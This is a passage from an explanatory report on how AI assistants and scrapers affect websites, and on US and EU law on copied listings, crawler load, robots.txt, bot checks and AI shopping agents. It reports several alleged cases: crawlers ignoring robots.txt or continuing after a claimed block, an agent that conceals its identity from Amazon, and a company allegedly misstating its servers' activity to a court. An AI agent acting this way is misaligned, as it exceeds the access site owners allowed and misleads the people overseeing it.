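ChatGPT has sent more visitors since then. In May 2026 it began to show more prominent links to brands, and visits from ChatGPT rose by about 150% in a week, according to figures from the traffic measurement company Similarweb reported by Search Engine Roundtable. About 60% of this traffic went to brands' home pages. An AI company can therefore greatly change how many people it sends to websites by redesigning its answers. But links to brands' home pages help the company that makes a product, not the magazine whose review ChatGPT used to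 recommend it. Shi and colleagues likewise found that sites funded by advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

### Evidence on copied listings

There is much less evidence on whether copied listings take visitors away. The studies above cover search engines and assistants, which usually link to some of their sources. A rival directory that copies listings competes for the same customers and has little reason to send them to the original site.

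The disputes between directories don't provide a figure for lost sales. CoStar's case against CREXi had produced no damages finding by March 2026. Even a damages award may be a poor measure of lost sales, since US copyright law lets some owners ask for a fixed sum per work instead of proving their loss.

The original site's loss depends on what the copier's customers would otherwise have done. Suppose a copied directory of wedding halls attracts 1,000 subscribers, and the original charges $100 a year. If 500 of them would have paid for the original, it loses $50,000 a year. If only 50 would have, it loses $5,000 a year from the same number of copied pages, and the other 950 people have gained a directory they would not have bought at the original's price.

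Amazon's Buy for Me is different because the shop still makes the sale. To measure its effect, Amazon would have to find out how many buyers would otherwise have gone to the shop's own site. The evidence from the shops that complained doesn't include that number.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Google could measure the effect of its summaries by hiding them from a random 1% of users for several months and telling each site how many visits came from each group. Suppose the 1% sends a site 1,000 visits a month. Without summaries, the other 99% should send about 99,000. If they send 90,000, the summaries take away about 9,000 visits a month, and if they send 105,000, the summaries add about 6,000. Agarwal and Sen's experiment uses the same method, but its 1,065 participants are too few to measure the effect on most individual sites.

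Letting publishers withdraw from the summaries would not show whether summaries take visitors away. Stronach says in *Study* that Google plans to test such controls in the UK first. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the summary from another newspaper's article and still place it above the links to both. The first newspaper might still lose as many readers, and wrongly conclude that summaries do no harm.

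OpenAI could run a similar test by giving new search features to randomly chosen users first, then comparing which websites they and other users visit and where they buy things. The comparison would include people who read about a shop in ChatGPT and then went to it directly, whom the crawl-to-refer ratio misses.

To test the effect of copied listings, a directory could license its entries for randomly chosen cities to a rival and withhold those for other cities. After a year, it could compare its subscriptions and enquiries between the two groups. A rival that had agreed to delete copied listings could do so one city at a time, in random order, which would allow the same comparison. The test would have to run long enough for customers to renew or cancel their subscriptions, since a directory can lose visits for months before it loses any income.

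## What the law says about copied listings and burdened servers

A directory that can prove it lost subscribers to a copier still needs a legal claim that covers the loss. In the United States, the main claim over server load requires proof of harm to the server, and copyright protects photographs and wording but not the facts that staff spent months collecting. The European Union also gives database makers a right that protects their investment in collecting and checking data. Operators in both places can sue for breach of their terms of use, though US courts disagree about how far those terms can be enforced.

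### eBay and the auction crawler

A chattel is a movable possession, such as a horse or a computer. Someone who interferes with another person's chattel and causes harm commits trespass to chattels, a claim much older than the internet. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, Judge Whyte (2000) applied it to a web crawler.

Bidder's Edge let people search more than 100 auction sites at once, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The two companies had tried to agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user ran a search, much as a user-triggered fetcher does today. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl all the listings and keep a copy, so it could answer faster and alert users to new items. When the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 network addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to rotating proxy servers.

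The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay said this was up to 1.53% of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge said it was no more than 1.11%. eBay claimed damages of $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months, based on Bidder's Edge's proportional share of the cost of the whole system. Whyte found the calculation flawed, partly because eBay had not shown that the crawling added anything to its costs. Read the Docs could show such an added cost, because a faulty crawler ran up a $5,000 bandwidth bill there.

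eBay also compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check its prices. Whyte replied that such robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and the other customers would never see them.

Whyte still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling without permission, because other auction search sites might otherwise do the same, and their combined load could slow eBay's site or bring it down. Twenty crawlers of the same size would have made 2 million requests a day, equal to a fifth of the searches that eBay's own users ran. He wrote that California law did not require eBay "to wait for such a disaster".

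Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website. Judge Whyte answered that eBay's servers were private property, that eBay gave the public only conditional access to them, and that it had told robots to stay out. By this reasoning, a robots.txt file can count in court as notice that a crawler lacks permission.

The order protected eBay's servers rather than its listings, so Bidder's Edge could still publish eBay's prices if it obtained them without a bot. Whyte issued the order before any trial, so he decided only that eBay was likely to win.

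### Actual harm after Intel v. Hamidi

In 2003 the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi had sent six emails criticising Intel's employment practices to about 35,000 of its employees, over the company's objections. According to Samson's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*, the court ruled for him four to three because the emails had not harmed Intel's computers. The majority wrote in *Intel v. Hamidi* that proving this kind of trespass in California requires evidence of an injury to the owner's property or legal interest in it.

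The *Hamidi* ruling did not reject Whyte's argument about imitators. According to a passage that Mondaq reproduces, Intel had shown neither an appreciable effect on its system nor a likelihood that others would replicate Hamidi's actions. But Whyte's statement that taking even a small part of eBay's capacity was an injury is hard to reconcile with *Hamidi*.

Later courts have applied the requirement strictly. The law firm Severson describes a California case whose plaintiffs said the defendants had copied computer files containing their private legal and medical information. Their claim of trespass to chattels failed because the files were undamaged and the plaintiffs could still use them. By that reasoning, copying a public list of wedding halls is not trespass to chattels either, unless the copying disrupts the server.

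The University of North Carolina's library would have little trouble proving harm, since crawlers kept readers out of its catalogue, but it doesn't know whom to sue. Even when an operator knows who runs the crawlers, a dozen of them may each add only 2% to the load, and each company can then say that its own crawler did no damage. The operator can respond with the imitation argument, that allowing one crawler would encourage others, and can support it with better evidence than eBay had, because the server logs can show that the other crawlers have already arrived.

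### Why facts are free to copy

US copyright law on directories comes from a dispute over telephone books, *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a larger area. Feist used them anyway and printed 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Rural sued, but lost in the Supreme Court.

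The Supreme Court held that copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. Rural had not created its customers' names, towns and telephone numbers, and alphabetical order was an obvious way to arrange them. The court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected compilers for their labour alone.

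A compiler can still own an original selection or arrangement of facts. If a magazine picks the 50 best halls for a winter wedding and groups them by mood, a rival can't reprint that list, but it can copy the halls' addresses and prices into its own.

Photographs usually qualify for copyright easily, because the photographer chooses the angle, the light and the moment. US courts do not protect a description such as "seats 180, $900 a day", because there are very few ways to write it and protecting the wording would in effect protect the fact. This rule is called merger. A description of a hall as "a low brick room that suits dancing better than speeches" has a much better claim, though a rival may still make the same point in its own words.

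The directory must also own the copyright in the material it sues over. It has no copyright in a picture that a hall's owner took and only allowed it to display. This is why ownership of the photographs matters so much in CoStar's case against CREXi.

An older US doctrine, "hot news" misappropriation, comes close to covering the complaint about free-riding. In 1918 the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival agency from selling the AP's fresh news reports, although the facts in them could not be copyrighted. Courts have since limited the claim to information that loses its value quickly. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a federal appeals court in New York also required that the free-riding be serious enough to threaten the product's existence or quality. A site that reports which halls have just had a cancellation might qualify, but a directory of addresses almost certainly would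 not.

### The ROSS ruling

ROSS Intelligence copied legal summaries to build a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the copying was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", despite the talk about the future of AI.

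Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but not the headnotes. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

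The ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025) covers 2,243 headnotes. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas, the trial judge, compared them one by one and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude ROSS had copied these 2,243. He had changed his mind about the case since 2023, when he refused to decide fair use without a trial.

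The appeals court first found that headnotes are original, even though they closely follow public documents, because an editor chooses which point to cover and how much context to include. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's finding that these decisions showed the "creative spark" that copyright requires. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats the judge's words exactly would qualify.

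US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair, and Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's view of each:

| Factor | ROSS's position | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | It used headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers | Both companies used them to help lawyers find law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best" |
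| Nature of the work | The headnotes were published and largely factual | This slightly favoured ROSS |
| Amount taken | It took less than a tenth of 1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes | Each headnote is a complete work, and ROSS didn't need any of them |
| Effect on the market | It served the public by widening access to the law | It was building a substitute for Westlaw |

ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. ROSS also relied on earlier cases in which courts let software companies copy a program to reach parts that copyright didn't protect. The court answered that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." It found that ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions and had used headnotes because it was quicker.

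That sentence may matter to directories, because a scraper that wants only the rents has to copy the whole page briefly, including the photographs, before discarding the rest. The scraper's owner can argue that this is the only way to reach the unprotected facts. The directory can reply that the owner could have collected the same facts by telephoning the 50,000 halls. *ROSS* gives the directory some support, but the cases differ because ROSS wanted the editors' wording that it copied, while this scraper would discard the wording.

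Montgomery-Reeves stated that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. This distinction matters mainly when judging the purpose of the copying. A company whose model writes poems, code and letters can argue that it used the copied text for a different purpose than the original author did, but ROSS could not plausibly argue this. The argument is weaker when a generative assistant answers a question about a hall by rephrasing the directory's entry, since people consult the directory for the same reason.

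Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect courts to test the ruling's reach almost immediately in pending AI cases. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, by Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. The objection has some force, since there are only so many accurate ways to summarise a legal rule in a sentence. If courts protect summaries that stay very close to the facts, a company can gain some control over the facts themselves, which *Feist* was supposed to prevent.

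### The European database right

Unlike US copyright law under *Feist*, EU law protects the investment made in a database. Under a 1996 directive, a company that makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of them, even if they are plain facts in alphabetical order. Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the database can start a new term.

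The EU database right belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU, so an American directory can't use it against a copier in Paris. Money spent creating the data also doesn't count toward qualifying for the right. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that a racing authority's spending on drawing up lists of runners did not qualify, because the authority was producing that information rather than collecting it. A directory that telephones halls to collect their dates therefore has a better case than a hall that publishes its own calendar.

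*Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013) shows how far the right can extend. Wegener ran AutoTrack, a Dutch site with up to 200,000 advertisements for used cars. Innoweb's search service, GasPedaal, passed each user's search to AutoTrack and other sites and combined the results, without keeping a copy of the advertisements. It searched AutoTrack about 100,000 times a day and showed a tiny part of the collection each time.

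The court still found that Innoweb was reusing a substantial part of the database, because its users could search all of AutoTrack without visiting the site. Wegener risked losing the advertising income that paid for its work. The court described such a service as close to a "parasitical" competing product. GasPedaal made about as many requests a day as Bidder's Edge, and it used the method eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to use, which would have reduced the load on eBay. This did not help Innoweb, because the European judges were concerned with Wegener's income, not its servers.

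The same court was more cautious in *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a job advertisement site. Melons ran a search engine that indexed such sites, showed brief details of each job and linked to the original advertisement. The court accepted that this extracted and reused the database's contents, but held that a database's maker could forbid it only if it threatened the maker's chance of earning back its investment. National judges also had to weigh the interest of users and competitors in access to the information.

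After *CV-Online*, it matters a great deal whether a copier sends people back to the source. A job site may gain applicants from a search engine that links to it, while a rival directory that keeps visitors to itself threatens the job site's income much more directly. A judge would need an estimate of lost customers to apply the test properly, and few sites have one.

The right also has a mixed record as an incentive for companies to build databases in Europe. Its supporters expected it to increase the number, but in 2005 the European Commission's own evaluation called that effect unproven. A leading industry directory listed about 3,100 European databases in 2004, almost exactly as many as in 1998, when the first countries applied the directive. The count doesn't show how many there would have been without the right. But it gives little support to the claim that companies will stop compiling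 facts unless the law protects them, and American companies went on compiling them after *Feist*.

Since 2019, EU law has allowed people to copy material they can lawfully read in order to analyse it by computer, but this exception does not permit a rival to publish the entries it copied. Owners can opt out of the exception, though for online material they must do so in a machine-readable form. An instruction against AI training may therefore have legal force in the EU that it lacks in the US, but judges are still working out which formats count.

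### Terms of use, and whether copyright law displaces them

An operator can also write a ban on scraping into its terms of use and sue a scraper for breaking the contract. This approach has worked for a database of facts. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings from over 3,000 directories. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy on disc and sold access to the listings online, although the licence on the disc forbade commercial use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings.

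Zeidenberg saw the licence on his screen and kept using the product, but the operator of a bot that fetches a public page may never have accepted the site's terms. Judge Whyte noted that it was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever agreed to eBay's terms. Meta lost a similar case in 2024 against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out.

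Federal law may override even a valid contract, which lawyers call preemption. A company can't use state law to recreate rights that Congress deliberately left out of the Copyright Act. Whyte rejected the preemption argument in eBay's case because the right to keep others off a physical machine is not a kind of copyright. The argument is more persuasive against a contract term that only forbids copying.

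In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024. He observed that X sold its own tools for extracting the same data, and he treated access to X's computers and copying of the posts as separate questions.

For its claims about access, X had to show that Bright Data's conduct had damaged it. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes Judge Alsup's finding that X "has not alleged any damage resulting from access through unauthorized means". This requirement is close to the one in *Hamidi*, so a website owner who calls a trespass a breach of contract still has to show harm.

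Alsup held that the freedom to copy public posts "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act", according to Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024). X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to display them. Enforcing a ban through its terms would have let X stop people from copying material it did not own, including facts that nobody can own, and from making uses that copyright law treats as fair. Courthouse News quotes Alsup's warning that this could create "information monopolies".

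The ruling rests on a less common version of preemption. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Alsup's, has often refused to apply that provision to contracts. Alsup instead asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Other judges are free to disagree with this approach. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* (2024) welcomes it as the right one, but calls the decision one of very few to use it in such a case.

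It also mattered to Alsup that X offered everyone the same terms. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) explains that two parties who negotiate can settle on their own balance of rights, but a standard form imposed on millions of people works much more like a copyright law. A directory that signs an individual data licence with a customer is therefore in a stronger position than one that relies on a notice at the foot of its pages.

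X later asked for permission to file a new complaint. In a November order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) restated what had been missing, which was either unauthorised access that caused damage or copied data in which X held a right that the Copyright Act did not displace. An operator with real evidence of overloaded servers might be able to show that damage. Better evidence of copying would not help if only public information was copied.

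Reddit's suit against Anthropic raises the same issue with an AI company as the defendant. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts and unfair competition. It made no copyright claim, since its users own what they write. Anthropic moved the case to federal court the next month, arguing that these were really copyright claims, and Reddit asked to have it sent back. The companies were fighting over whether copyright law displaced Reddit's claims before they reached what Anthropic's bots had done.

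Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. If so, they made about as many requests in 11 months as Bidder's Edge made in a day. That is a very weak basis for claiming that they burdened a site of Reddit's size. Reddit sells licences to its data, and its stronger complaint is that Anthropic took the data without buying one. That complaint is also the one that most resembles a copyright claim.

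European operators may have more freedom to rely on contracts. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a flight comparison site that took data from Ryanair's website. It held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the 1996 directive does not limit the restrictions its owner can impose by contract. National law still determines whether the scraper accepted those restrictions.

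### A directory copied slowly

Suppose a rival copies the directory of 50,000 wedding and meeting halls discussed earlier, taking one page every 52 seconds for a month. The directory's staff collected each hall's rent, capacity and telephone number, and wrote a short description of it. They photographed 10,000 of the halls, and the halls' owners supplied the other pictures. All the pages are public, so laws against breaking into computers or getting around technical barriers matter little here.

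If each page takes a fifth of a second of processor time, and processor time costs 5 cents an hour, serving the whole copy costs the directory about 14 cents. The table compares the claims the directory would have as an American company suing in California with those it would have as an Irish company suing in Ireland.

| Claim | American directory | Irish directory |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the server | Almost certainly fails, with 14 cents of computing and no slowdown | Depends on Irish law, but the harm is just as small |
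| Copyright in the 10,000 staff photographs | Strong | Strong |
| Copyright in the descriptions | Good for distinctive wording, poor for bare facts | Broadly similar |
| Copyright in rents, capacities and telephone numbers | Fails | Fails |
| Database right | Does not exist | Strong, if the copying threatens its income |
| Breach of terms of use | Weak if the rival never accepted them, and copyright law may displace them | Possible if the rival accepted them |

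The American company should register its photographs early. US law generally requires registration before a suit over an American work. An owner who registered in time can ask for at least $750 per infringed work without proving a loss, though a court may treat a whole collection as one work. If the company wins, the court can order the rival to take down the photographs and the distinctive descriptions. The rival can still replace them with its own and keep publishing all 50,000 rents.

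The Irish company can try to stop that too. If half its subscribers leave for the copy, it can no longer recover the cost of its annual checks, which is the kind of harm that *CV-Online* requires. The company's records of staff time would prove the investment, and the cancellations would help show the threat.

If the rival instead uses a language model to extract only the facts and write new descriptions, the American company loses most of its copyright claim. AI has made it cheap to do this for 50,000 pages. The Irish company's claim barely changes, because the database right doesn't depend on the wording.

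The Irish claim would be weaker if the halls' owners entered their own listings, since the directory would have less investment to protect. It would also be weaker if the rival showed only each hall's name and town and linked to the directory for the rest. The judge would then have to decide whether those links brought the directory more subscribers than the rival took away.

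## Where public scraping ends and access to private data begins

Computer-access law concerns whether a company was allowed to open a page, while copyright and contract claims mostly concern what it does with the pages it copies.

Many disputes fall between reading a public page and breaking into a database. The table shows how the main US statute on computer access applies to six cases, again using the directory of wedding halls.

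| What the bot reaches | Example | Does the US statute forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| An open page | A hall's public entry | Probably not |
| An open page after the site objects | The same entry, after the directory has sent a letter and blocked the bot's addresses | Probably not in the western states, though a 2013 ruling there said it could |
| A page behind a bot check | An entry shown only to visitors who pass a CAPTCHA | Unsettled, and recent suits rely on a copyright statute instead |
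| A page behind a user's login | A subscriber's saved enquiries, opened by the subscriber's AI agent | May depend on whose computer contacts the site |
| A file exposed by mistake | A customer list left at an address that needs no password | Unsettled |
| A system entered past its controls | The directory's internal files | Yes, if a person did it intentionally |

### Gates that are up or down

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an anti-hacking law that companies have also used against price comparison services. It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

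The CFAA doesn't define "authorization", and for years courts disagreed about whether someone could violate it just by breaking a rule on how to use a computer. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money. His department forbade this, but the court ruled for him because his login entitled him to open those records. Ropes & Gray explain that a person exceeds authorised access by opening files or databases that are off limits to them, not by opening permitted ones for an improper purpose.

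The court described access as a gate that is either up or down. On this view, a company that copies a page to compete with its publisher has not broken into anything, however unfair the copying may be. But the court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

### Craigslist, LinkedIn and Meta

3Taps copied housing ads from Craigslist, a classified ads site, and supplied them to PadMapper, which showed them on a map. Craigslist told 3Taps by letter to stop and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept copying through proxies and argued that everyone has permission to open a public page.

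In August 2013 Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss Craigslist's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim against 3Taps. He reasoned that a shop can open its doors to the public and still ban one disruptive person, and that Craigslist had withdrawn 3Taps's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter and blocking its IP addresses. 3Taps settled in 2015 for $1 million, which Craigslist agreed to donate to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting 3Taps. Critics objected that the ruling let a business use a hacking law to keep public information from competitors.

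The Ninth Circuit took a different view in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and took steps to block it, much as Craigslist had done with 3Taps. In April 2022, the court reasoned that a page open to everyone has no access restriction, so a visitor doesn't need authorisation to read it. It left in place an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ while the case continued, because hiQ's business might not have survived otherwise.

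The *hiQ* court was ruling on a temporary order, so it had to find only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA. It did not settle whether scraping public pages is legal, though people often cite the case as proof that it is. Its reasoning is still hard to reconcile with *3Taps*, and it carries more weight because it came from an appeals court. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states can still follow Judge Breyer's reasoning instead.

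hiQ then lost on other grounds. A district judge found in November 2022 that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The next month it accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. LinkedIn therefore won through its contract after failing to get what it wanted through the hacking law.

A contract is less useful against a bot that never logs in. Meta's suit against Bright Data failed on this point in January 2024. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta argued that its terms barred the company from scraping either site. Judge Edward Chen held that the terms applied to people's use of the services as account holders and did not stop Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had not shown that Bright Data scraped while logged in.

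These cases give operators a reason to put more of their pages behind a login. A password restricts access in the sense the CFAA requires, and anyone who creates an account has to accept the site's terms. But a login also keeps out casual readers and search engines.

### Whether robots.txt controls access

Some companies have turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Film studios have used it against software that unlocks DVDs. Several recent suits test whether it also covers the barriers websites use against bots.

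Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, argued that its robots.txt files were a measure that controlled access to its articles. It alleged that it had used the files to tell OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away and that the crawler took its articles anyway. Stein (2025) dismissed this claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025. He wrote that the files control access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore the request and open the page without a password or code.

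Stein added that even if robots.txt did count as a control, ignoring it would not be circumvention, because the DMCA requires something closer to decrypting a file or breaking into a system. He was ruling on a secondary claim, and OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss Ziff Davis's main claim that training on its articles infringed copyright.

An earlier case, *Healthcare Advocates* (2007), had treated a robots.txt file as a technical control. Stein distinguished it because the Wayback Machine normally read a site's robots.txt file and refused to show the archived pages the file covered, which did stop people from viewing them. The contrast suggests that operators could make their servers refuse the bots named in robots.txt, so that a bot would have to get past an actual refusal.

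Robots.txt can help a website operator show that a crawler's owner knew the crawler was unwelcome, as the eBay case suggests, even if the file is not an access control.

### Google, Reddit and SerpApi

Unlike robots.txt, a bot check refuses visitors who fail it. In January 2025 Google introduced one called SearchGuard, which sends a small test to browsers it doesn't recognise. A person's browser answers without the person noticing, while most automated systems fail and get no results. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells data copied from Google's results. Google accuses it of disguising automated searches as human ones to get past SearchGuard.

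Google sued under the DMCA in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports two reasons. First, Google had conceded that only some of its results pages contain copyrighted material, and the DMCA does not protect pages that have none. Second, other pages include licensed pictures, but the DMCA covers an access control only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not said what its licences allowed.

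The judge let Google revise its claim over the licensed pictures. She dismissed that claim too on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the order gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint again.

Reddit has had more success with a suit about the same bot check. Reddit alleges that SerpApi copied its posts from Google's results and that Perplexity used them to answer questions. Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit pursue DMCA claims against both companies, as Whitford (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*.

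SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge responded by comparing SearchGuard to a house door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found that Reddit had supplied what Google's complaint lacked, by describing an agreement that required Google to protect Reddit's content from unauthorised access.

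The two judges disagree less than the results suggest. Gonzalez Rogers also thought Google had adequately described circumvention, and she rejected SerpApi's argument that Google had no right to sue. Her objections were about what material was behind the check and who had authorised the check. In ruling on the complaints, both judges had to assume the allegations were true, so neither has decided what SerpApi did.

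The wedding hall directory would have a better case than Google if it put a bot check in front of its entries, because it owns the copyright in 10,000 of the photographs and would be running the check itself. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, it would have no DMCA claim for a page that showed only a rent and a telephone number. Adding one of its own photographs to the page might change that, even though the scraper wants only the rent.

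The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every page as a separate act, a rival that got past the check on those 10,000 entries would owe at least $2 million, more than three times what the directory spent in its first year. A judge might well hesitate to impose that much liability for copying unprotected facts just because a photograph was involved.

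### An agent in a customer's account

A login clearly restricts access to a page, but companies dispute who may use the account holder's password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), people had given their Facebook logins to Power Ventures, a company that gathered their social media accounts in one place. Facebook told the company to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the company's access after that was unauthorised, even though the users had agreed to it.

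Amazon made a similar argument against Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. Cooley reports that she considered Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

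The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August because it concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the court said that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent.

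The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray note that the judges in that case had assumed, without much discussion, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers. In the August ruling, whether the company itself accesses the servers is the central issue. Courts may therefore treat two agents differently if one runs on the customer's laptop and the other in the AI company's data centre, even when both buy the same item from the same account.

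That is a workable rule for a hacking law, but it does little to protect privacy. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, and a screenshot of an account page can show a customer's address and past orders. The customer can agree to share this information, but may not realise how much the assistant sends.

The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open claims under other laws and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

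Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the August reasoning would not protect Perplexity for those contacts.

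The previous evening, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. A site can block an agent this way without a court order, but only while it can tell the agent from a person.

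Enforcing terms of service may shift the legal risk to customers, because they accepted the terms. In comments on the ruling that appear below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could become liable by accident if they have to check each site's rules before using a tool there. He accepts that operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

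### Files left open by mistake

Sometimes an operator fails to restrict access to data it meant to keep private. In 2010, two men collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's website, which returned an address to anyone who sent it a valid device number. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, of conspiring to violate the CFAA. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The judges noted in a footnote that they had seen no evidence that anyone got past a password or similar barrier, but they did not base their decision on this.

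If only technical barriers count, a file exposed by mistake is as open as a home page. That is hard to accept when the file contains other people's details, since neither AT&T nor its customers had chosen to publish those addresses. Whether the bot's owner knew the data was private seems a better test. A crawler that follows a stray link may collect a customer list before any person notices, but a company that recognises what it has and keeps using it has a much weaker excuse.

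Sammy Gorin found a password-protected wholesale product on Amazon's Buy for Me, but it is unclear whether a bot got past the password or the shop's software also showed the product somewhere else. The two explanations belong at different points on the scale, and the shop's server logs would be the best way to tell which is correct.

### Public pages and privacy law

An open page can also contain information about people who never agreed to have it collected. A LinkedIn member may want recruiters to see newly added skills but not want their employer warned that they might leave. hiQ sold such predictions, and the CFAA ruling in its favour did not settle whether selling them violated members' privacy rights.

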